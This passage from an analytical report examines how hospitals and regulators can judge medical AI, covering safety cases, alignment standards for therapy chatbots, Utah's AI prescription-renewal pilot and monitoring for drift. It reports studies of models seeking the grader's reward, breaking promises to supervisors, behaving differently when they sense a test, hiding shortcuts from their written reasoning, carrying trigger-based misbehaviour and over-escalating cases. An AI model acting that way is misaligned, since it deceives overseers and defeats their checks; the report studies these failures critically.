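The evidence is accurate but covers only letters, and the patient can learn about the leukaemia from the confirmation. The clinic could fix this by replacing the text box with a short list of neutral reasons. The person who wrote the case would probably not have found the problem, because she had assumed that letters were the only route. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case for it. A developer has an interest in finding its own case convincing, so someone without that interest should write the risk case.

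Clymer and colleagues divide the work into six steps. Developers describe the whole system and its setting, list the outcomes they consider unacceptable, and justify their assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody will change the agent's permissions. They then split the system into parts, check whether any part alone could cause one of those outcomes, and check whether several parts together could. The clinic would have needed the last step, because the agent and the booking system are each harmless alone.

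Clymer and colleagues' paper is about catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, but a hospital can make the same kinds of argument about smaller harms. It can argue that the system is unable to cause the harm even without restrictions. For example, software that can only choose between appointment times cannot write anything about leukaemia. The hospital can also argue that something prevents the harm, as the missing permission was supposed to do, or that the system could cause the harm but can be trusted not to. For much more powerful AI, Clymer and colleagues add a fourth kind of argument, in which people defer to AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

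An argument from trust has to account for what the system aims at, unlike an argument that the system cannot cause a harm or that something prevents the harm. Developers have to show that the system behaved well in reliable tests under many different conditions, and that it will continue to behave well in use. Real patients may differ from the test cases, and an input too rare to appear in testing may still turn up among millions of conversations. The system might also be behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that ruling this out would probably require fundamental advances in research.

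### Alignment plausibility

*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes a standard that arguments from trust should meet in health care. All three authors work at the global health organisation PATH, and Mateen is also at University College London. They are mainly concerned about chatbots that people use for mental health support, which they think come from an industry that profits from keeping users engaged.

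They say the other two kinds of argument are not enough for a therapy chatbot. Any system that can hold a therapy conversation can also give a harmful answer. Filters can block a dangerous message, but some harm builds up over weeks of messages that each look harmless. For example, a man who is afraid of crowds might ask a chatbot every Friday whether he can skip a party. If it reassures him each time, he may have stopped going out after a few months.

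People trust human therapists partly because the profession has an ethical code, training instils it, and a supervisor reviews each therapist's work. Williams and colleagues want AI to have an equivalent of each, and they call these three equivalents levels.

The first level is value specification. Some developers already write a constitution, a document that sets out the values a language model should follow. Williams and colleagues find the existing ones too general. A commitment to users' wellbeing does not specify that a chatbot should withhold reassurance from the man who avoids parties, or gently question a distorted belief instead of agreeing with it. They want developers to write a clinical constitution with the health professions and people who have experienced mental illness. It should allow a range of therapeutic approaches and suit the culture of the people it serves. Writing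 the values down also lets clinicians, regulators and patients object to them.

The next level is training. In a method called constitutional AI, one language model compares possible answers and picks those that fit the constitution better. Developers train a second model to imitate these choices, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Each step only approximates the one before, so the chatbot may learn a distorted version of even an excellent constitution. If the judging model has learned to keep users engaged, alignment is "effectively supervising itself". Williams and colleagues recommend selecting training text more carefully, using ratings informed by clinicians, and rewarding answers that help patients even if they would rather hear something else. They concede that developers have few reliable ways to detect alignment failures during training.

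The third level is oversight while the system is in use, modelled on clinical supervision. It would track how a person's conversations develop over weeks and months, whereas most current checks screen for signs of acute danger, such as a suicidal message.

The paper illustrates the standard with an assurance case for TheraGPT, a fictional therapy product, meant to show that people can trust it to benefit its users and not harm them. The case rests on three claims, one for each level, and each claim divides into smaller ones that the developer supports with its methods and test results. When oversight finds a problem, the developer revises the constitution or the training. The case covers one product for a defined use and population, so a developer that changes the underlying model would have to re-examine the case.

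The name comes from biological plausibility, which regulators already look for in new medical products. For example, the maker of a cuffless blood pressure monitor explains how the light that the skin absorbs tracks blood flow. With that explanation, good test results are less likely to be a coincidence. Williams and colleagues think an account of a system's values, training and oversight could support its test results in the same way.

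They acknowledge that a regulator can check a claim about blood flow against a mature science of physiology, but that the science needed to check a claim about alignment "does not yet exist at comparable depth". They see this as a reason to adopt the standard now, because it would push developers to create the missing methods. That is a good argument for asking developers to submit such a case, but a weaker one for approving products based on it.

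Even mature science can support a plausible but wrong conclusion. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats often come before sudden death. In a later randomised trial, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

### Are the three levels enough?

Williams and colleagues write that their three claims are each necessary and "together sufficient". Applied to TheraGPT, the argument is:

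1. The developer has specified values that suit a therapist's role.
2. Training has embedded those values in TheraGPT.
3. Oversight detects and corrects departures from them.
4. Therefore people can trust TheraGPT not to harm its users and to benefit them.

The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. TheraGPT could have excellent values and still get a fact wrong, for example by telling a patient on antidepressants that she can safely add St John's wort, which can interact dangerously with them. Defenders could reply that a good clinical constitution would require competence, as professional codes do. They would then need separate evidence that TheraGPT's medical information is accurate.

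Williams and colleagues ask for evidence that TheraGPT conforms to its values in practice, but a therapy can meet every professional standard and still leave its users just as depressed. Showing a benefit requires comparing people who use TheraGPT with similar people who don't. Oversight may also come too late. If a dangerous pattern takes six weeks to recognise, oversight can protect later users but not one who has already killed himself.

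The levels may also fail together. Suppose training leaves TheraGPT with harmful habits in 50 out of 1,000 kinds of conversation, and oversight misses a fifth of them. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, 10 remain. But if the developer uses the same language model to judge answers in training and to review conversations later, it may miss all 50 both times.

The three levels are not strictly necessary either, because a program that can only send replies written by clinicians could be safe without being trained to have values. The levels are more useful as a list of what any argument from trust should cover. A regulator should add accuracy, patients' outcomes and the speed of oversight to that list.

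The claim that training has embedded the right values is the hardest to support. A developer will point to good behaviour in tests, but that behaviour may have more than one explanation.

### The same behaviour from different goals

A system's goal here means whatever its behaviour continues to track when circumstances change. A system can have a goal in this sense without consciousness or desire. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that seemed to detect pneumonia on X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. Its answers looked right as long as the hospital was a good predictor of the disease.

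Suppose a chatbot's training has given it one of two goals. Either it does what helps the patient, or it does what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. After the chatbot passes a test, the odds that it has the goal of helping the patient are

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of passing if it helps the patient ÷ chance of passing if it pleases the grader).

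If the grader rewards helpful answers, a chatbot that aims to help and one that aims to please the grader will pass equally often, so passing any number of tests leaves the odds that the chatbot aims to help unchanged. Suppose instead that researchers find a situation in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, and a chatbot that aims to please the grader would pass only half as often as one that aims to help. Each pass then doubles the odds, provided the tests are independent.

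Alignment tests are good evidence only if the model does not recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such tests. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user's and the grader's preferences as a test and followed the user. In such cases, the model may be doing what the user wants in order to get a good score.

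### Bad medical advice with broad effects

Training a model on one subject can also change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In the experiment that started this line of research, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrower set of examples, in this case computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

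In 2025 Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice. It appeared in models of different families and sizes, and even a very small change to a model's weights could cause it. A follow-up, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), used 168 questions from other subjects, eight times each, to test a model trained on bad medical advice. The model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time (360 of 1,344). Models trained on bad financial and sports advice did so 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

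*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. A clinician checking a training set would notice an instruction never to see a doctor, but might well miss a small mistake in a technical answer.

These experiments don't imply that fine-tuning a model on a hospital's own records will corrupt it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful training with training on good answers to the same questions. Across eight models, the good answers caused almost no misalignment. But a hospital could unknowingly train on bad answers and then test the model only on medicine. It might find and correct the medical mistakes without learning that the model had also changed in other ways.

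Wider tests also have problems. Many studies ask fewer than about fifty questions, and the measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways, so a single alignment score may not show whether a model has become dangerous or merely too eager to agree. Some remedies only hide the problem, leaving a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

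Researchers disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread. Some think it strengthens a persona, a pattern of behaviour the model had already learned from text by or about bad people. Others emphasise the intention the examples imply, or the mechanics of training. One test by Betley and colleagues supports the idea that intention matters. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

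### Learning to please the grader

Modern language models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which they try many answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether this teaches a model to pursue the score itself, which they call reward-seeking.

They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and changed what the models had learned about the grader. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed that tool to finish its task.

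| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. An ordinary test would produce only one of the two columns. If the model had learned that its grader rewards honesty, it would keep its promise 91% of the time and look fairly trustworthy.

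Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. The results are also limited because the versions of o3 had received no safety training, so they were not the model OpenAI released, and because all the tests involved computer tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader increased less clearly over the run.

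The usual remedy for a model that has learned a proxy for the intended goal is to train it on more varied examples, so that the proxy stops working. This may not remove a tendency to please the grader, because pleasing the grader works in every example that has one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for how such traits spread during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that succeed everywhere, such as seeking reward.

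If a grader gives a medical chatbot credit for telling patients to see a doctor, the chatbot may learn to say this in every answer, even to patients who have just seen one. It would then pass a test that checks for this advice without having learned which patients need a doctor.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a way to see what they are aiming at. Developers can spoil this evidence by penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, to the reasoning itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there.

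According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% increase, 126 at the end.

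| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the reasoning mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, but someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a small improvement. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The first run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

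### How strong the evidence about goals is

A model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to obtain. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of the transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. But written reasoning can leave out what produced an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports that some models, when asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, wrote plausible arguments for answering yes to both. The rate reached 13% for one model in commercial use but was 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

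Written reasoning deserves some weight as evidence. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the information it needs must appear somewhere in the text, although *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind, points out that people may not be able to understand it. OpenAI's researchers found in March 2026 that models have difficulty controlling what they write in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide anything there (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*). But according to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and nobody knew when it came out because the test for it did not yet exist. Reasoning about deceiving a grader is therefore fairly strong evidence of a problem, but innocent reasoning is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

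Højmark and colleagues changed what a model had learned about its grader. This gives better evidence because it shows what causes the behaviour, but it covers only the situations they tested and requires the ability to retrain the model.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic altered the internal representation of the grader in the newer Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training score fell, which suggests that the representation was influencing its behaviour.

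*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of activations that was present before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned this way produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards. If these results hold for other models, developers could check for some kinds of misalignment before fine-tuning.

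This evidence is much better than what existed when Clymer and colleagues wrote, but most of it concerns bad goals. Researchers can create a bad tendency in the laboratory, find traces of it and sometimes remove it. They have no test that shows that a model's goals are good, and a model without one known bad pattern may have others. Clymer and colleagues' argument from trust is therefore still too weak to justify letting a language model make decisions on its own that could kill a patient.

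Hospitals are also poorly placed to collect such evidence, since few can retrain the models they buy or examine their activations. They can ask the developer whether training ever penalised the model's written reasoning, whether anyone tested how the model behaves when its grader rewards something its users don't want, and who outside the company has tried to rebut the case for alignment. If the developer can't answer, the hospital should use the model only where a dosing limit, restricted permissions or an effective human check would prevent the worst outcome.

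## What a staged release shows, with Utah's prescription pilot as the example

A hospital or regulator can also gather evidence about a system by using it under supervision. In a staged release, an organisation gives the system more autonomy as evidence from earlier stages comes in, much as a hospital lets a trainee surgeon do more as she shows she is competent. One of the best-documented medical examples is a pilot in Utah, where an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state has published its agreement with the company, its correspondence with critics and a frank memorandum on information the system can't access.

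### How the pilot works

Utah's legislature created an Office of AI Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that regulates a profession can together waive state rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is final despite its title, took effect on 24 October 2025 for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

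A patient who needs a renewal proves her identity online and photographs the bottle or its label. The system looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The service costs $4 and covers about 190 medicines, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

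Human review decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement counts "the first 250 patients processed through the system", whatever medicines they take. The health law scholar Michelle Mello reads it the same way in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Some accounts instead apply these numbers separately to each group of medicines. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) attributed that rule to Doctronic, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) repeats it. Doctronic may choose to do more than the agreement requires. The list of medicines has at least nine groups, so 250 patients in each would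 make at least 2,250.

The first phase does not end automatically at 250 patients, because the state also wants evidence of consistent safety. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that in July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every renewal and Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon.

### Escalation, reports and liability

The AI must pass a case to a physician if it finds conflicting information, a newer prescription with a different dose, or signs that the medicine may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

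Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often reviewing physicians agreed with it, and what patients complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but this wording does not require it to look for harm. If a man faints because his blood pressure tablets are now too strong, he will probably go to an emergency department, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The agreement also lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score the AI must reach. The office can end the pilot at any time for any reason.

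Patients keep their legal remedies, and Doctronic must cover claims against the state. In return, the licensing division will not act against the company for letting software authorise renewals, or against a clinician just for being the named prescriber. Doctronic is also exempt from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But in the terms of service that the state reviewed in May 2026, the company asserted that it could not be liable for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The insurance is of little use to patients if these terms stop them from claiming on it.

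### The dispute with the medical board

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Their letter is dated 20 April 2026, although Perrone dates it to March. The members objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check whether the medicine is still right for the patient, given the dose, the side effects and any other medicines the patient takes. Without that check, patients may spend years on a medicine that no longer suits them.

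The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. It also said the board should have deliberated in a public meeting.

This is a good answer to the request for immediate suspension, since stopping the pilot at that point would have prevented little harm, but it is a weaker answer to the board's main argument, about what happens when physicians no longer approve each renewal. The complaint about consultation was also fair. According to Perrone, none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the office has since set up a joint working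 group with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

### What the system can't see

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) addresses the hardest clinical objection, which is that Surescripts only lists the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. A health record may also show failing kidneys, low blood pressure, a pregnancy, or a hospital stay during which a doctor stopped the medicine. The office considered three options: (A) require access to the record or a free video appointment, (B) recommend both and record why patients decline, or (C) change nothing. It recommended B.

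The office mainly argued that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill from their own records. A strict requirement for a full record would also exclude many people without a regular doctor, who may benefit most from the pilot. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no regular doctor. The office conceded that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient, and that past test results matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

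The memorandum's weakest argument is that the list already excludes the medicines for which a record matters most. In the same document, the office recommended removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and requiring current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots and a blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. In effect, it recommended something close to option A for a few risky medicines and option B for the rest. That is a sensible policy, but it suggests that the original list was too broad.

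Four researchers made the objection more sharply in "When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription", published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 31 August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, they noted that public documents do not show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and wrote that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Without that data, the rules would not escalate the case of a woman whose kidneys are failing without symptoms, even if she answered every question honestly.

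The researchers also compared who is responsible when a doctor makes a mistake and when the AI does. After a doctor's error, a patient can turn to a named clinician, a licensing board and an insurer, whereas responsibility for the AI's error is spread among the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. In May, the office had proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap on damages for renewals. The researchers still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration, so the changes may not have taken effect when they wrote.

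### What the results show

In May, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report them as percentages, which work out roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only a second physician agreed | 4 |
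| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated the case, and the physician thought this appropriate | 19 |
| AI escalated the case, and the physician thought this overcautious | 9 |

Doctronic has said publicly that its AI agrees with human doctors 97% of the time. The figure probably comes from these data, since at least one of two physicians approved 70 of the 72 recommended renewals. On first review, physicians approved only 91%. A second physician then reviewed only the cases the first had queried, so this step could only raise the agreement rate. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

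On 22 October 2026 the radio station KUER published later figures, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. Most requests therefore did not end in the quick renewal that is the pilot's main attraction. The completed share is far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal in the first five months, but the two figures may count different things, since a patient who asks for a medicine that isn't on the list, or gives up halfway, never gets a recommendation.

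Physicians flagged 13 of the renewals they reviewed for safety concerns, and in each case both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic does not give the number reviewed, so the exact rate is unknown. It would be 0.6% if physicians reviewed all 2,317 requests and 2.2% if they reviewed only 600. Because a physician reviewed them in advance, these renewals should not have reached a pharmacy, but an AI working alone would presumably have sent them.

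Doctronic reports no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page also recorded no serious safety incidents and rated the risk in the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

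### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals for 250 different patients and find nothing dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that any one renewal is a failure, and assume that the cases are independent, so that one failure makes another no more likely. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is then

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

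(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if there are no failures in *n* cases, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, meaning that a higher rate would produce a record with no failures less than one time in 20.

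| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Even a first phase with no errors would therefore rule out only fairly common failures. Showing that fatal mistakes are rarer than 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 requests without one. At the pilot's pace through September, collecting that many would take almost ten years, so a release of this size can't show it. Confidence that fatal mistakes are that rare has to come from other measures, such as leaving the most dangerous medicines off the list.

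The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 60%, a failure comes to light with probability 0.6*p*, so the data show only that 0.6*p* is below 3/*n*. Dividing by 0.6 gives

*p* < 5/*n*.

The bound rises from 1.2% to 2% for 250 cases, and from 0.24% to 0.4% for 1,250. Doctors may catch fewer than 60% of errors, given how often they accept a machine's wrong advice.

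The renewals are also probably not independent of one another. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come straight back to renew a second or third medicine. If the AI has misunderstood a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong, so three renewals for one patient provide less evidence than one renewal for each of three patients.

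The bound also applies to the average patient, not to each medicine. If 250 patients were divided evenly among nine groups of medicines, each group would have about 28, and its failure rate could be as high as about 10% even if reviewers found no failures. For a medicine that only ten patients took, the rate could be as high as 26%. Reviewing 250 patients in every group would lower the bound to 1.2% for each, so it matters whether the agreement counts 250 patients per group or in total.

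The pilot had 13 failures, so the 3 in the formula becomes about 21. The rate of renewals that both reviewers would flag could then be as high as 0.9% if physicians reviewed 2,317 requests, or 3.4% if they reviewed 600.

### Why agreement is not correctness

The reviewing physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose 100 patients ask to renew chlorthalidone, which can lower potassium to dangerous levels, and five of them have low potassium but feel well. The AI has no potassium results and approves all 100, and the physician, reading the same answers, does too. They agree on every renewal, but both are wrong about the five patients with low potassium.

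An AI can also agree with doctors by copying their bad habits. If busy doctors renew most requests after a glance, a system that does the same will match them nearly every time. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret, because a physician who asks for another blood test may be more cautious than the patient needs. To find out who was right, someone has to track what happens to the patients.

### When the patients or the task change

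A bound on the failure rate from one group of patients may not hold for the next. Suppose the AI wrongly renews prescriptions in 0.2% of simple cases and 4% of complicated ones, such as patients with kidney disease who take several medicines. If 10% of cases are complicated, the overall failure rate is 0.58%, well within the 1.2% bound. If more people hear about the service and the share of complicated cases rises to 40%, the failure rate becomes 1.72%, which exceeds the bound even though the software hasn't changed.

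Doctronic may change the software as well. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians thought many escalations were overcautious. In the May results, physicians judged 9 of every 100 cases to be overcautious escalations, but they agreed with the AI's decision to escalate another 19. With a looser threshold, the AI would probably approve some of those 19 too. The company also hopes to add injectable medicines, which it had left out for safety. Mello warns of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor extends a system after its approval with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

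Utah has already allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. In October 2026 it also authorised an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne, although doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots also include physical therapy after childbirth. The health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

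A renewal relies on a clinician's earlier diagnosis, but a first prescription for acne requires the AI to recognise the condition and choose a treatment. Doctronic's results therefore provide almost no evidence about how well an AI can do this, and the state is right to start again with full review. Using outside evaluators also corrects a weakness of the first pilot, in which the company's own physicians assessed the AI's work.

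### What a better-designed release would measure

Before any patient uses the system, the developer can run it on old renewal requests for which the full medical record exists. The AI is given only the information it would have in practice, while independent physicians judge the same requests with the whole record. The difference between their decisions measures how much harm the missing information could cause, without putting anyone at risk. In Utah, this would have provided evidence on the dispute about health records before launch.

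Before physicians stop checking renewals in advance, the state should plant errors in some of them and measure how many the physicians catch. Physicians from outside the company should also re-read a random sample of the renewals the first reviewer approved, without knowing what the AI or that reviewer decided.

The state should set the pass mark before it sees any results. Suppose it will accept at most one unsafe renewal in 200, and reviewers catch 60% of planted errors. The rule then requires 3/(0.6 × 0.005) = 1,000 cases without a failure. If reviewers find one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the requirement rises to roughly 1,600 cases with no second failure. Applying this to all nine groups of medicines would take at least 9,000 patients, far more than the pilot has attracted. A small programme could instead let the most common low-risk medicines move to the next stage and keep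 advance review for blood thinners.

Before physicians check only a sample of renewals, the state should collect patients' blood test results, hospital visits and missed doses for several months after each renewal, and compare them with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. Ideally, patients would be randomly assigned to the AI, since people who choose it may be healthier or more comfortable with technology. The comparison has to include patients the AI turned away, because they can also be harmed, for example by running out of heart medicine while waiting for an appointment.

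A new medicine, a looser threshold or a new version of the model should restart the count for the cases it affects. If Doctronic tunes its system to approve renewals it previously would not have approved, physicians should review those renewals in advance, even if other renewals have already reached the final phase.

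## Keeping the system aligned and correctable in use

Even a well-designed release tests a system only on the patients, staff and software present at the time. Drift is a later change in any of these that makes the earlier evidence less valid. A hospital has to notice drift, correct the system and sometimes stop it.

### What changes after approval

If a disease becomes rarer, a system's alarms become less useful even if its accuracy stays the same. When 10% of patients have the disease, half the alarms from a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity are correct. When 1% have it, one alarm in 12 is correct. The mix of patients can change too, for example when a hospital opens a ward for the elderly.

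Clinical practice also changes. Software that predicts which patients will get worse may have learned to treat an order for a lactate blood test as a bad sign, because doctors ordered the test only when they were worried. If the hospital starts testing everybody on admission, the software will overestimate the risk for healthy patients. A successful system can also distort the data used to retrain it. If nurses treat every patient it flags and most of them recover, those patients will look low-risk in the records, and the retrained version may stop flagging similar patients.

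Many health products run on another company's language model, which that company may replace. Users also change their habits. Doctors who trust a system check it less and may lose some of their own skill, and patients may learn which answers get them a quick prescription. Values change too, for example when a new guideline gives more weight to quality of life. McKinlay and colleagues point out that autonomous agents may also shape people's values, so patients' growing satisfaction with a system does not prove that it serves them better.

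### A sepsis alarm in the pandemic

In early 2020, a widely used American alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, started going off far more often. Epic, which sells electronic health records, had developed it. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues counted its alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alarm off in April 2020.

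These figures don't show how many alerts were wrong. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, and the patients still in hospital were probably sicker than usual, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. A hospital has to check what happened to the patients to find out, which takes longer than counting alerts. The number of alerts is still worth watching because it is available the same day.

### How long a doubled error rate takes to detect

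Consider a hospital whose software decides 4,000 cases a month and gets 2% of them wrong. A doctor re-examines a random sample and counts the errors. If she checks *n* cases and the error rate is *p*, she finds *np* errors on average, with a standard deviation of

√(*np*(1 − *p*)).

In a month with 400 cases, the hospital expects an average of 8 errors, with a standard deviation of 2.8. It sets its alarm limit three standard deviations above the average, at 16.4, so it investigates any month with 17 or more errors.

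Then the error rate doubles to 4%. The doctor now finds an average of 16 errors a month, which is still below the limit. The chance of finding 17 or more is 43% a month, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.43, or 2.3 months. Meanwhile, the software makes 80 extra errors a month across all 4,000 cases.

| Cases checked each month | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of an alarm each month after the rate doubles | Average wait | Extra errors during the wait |
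|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 11% | 9.4 months | 750 |
| 400 | 17 | 43% | 2.3 months | 180 |
| 1,600 | 49 | 98% | 1 month | 80 |

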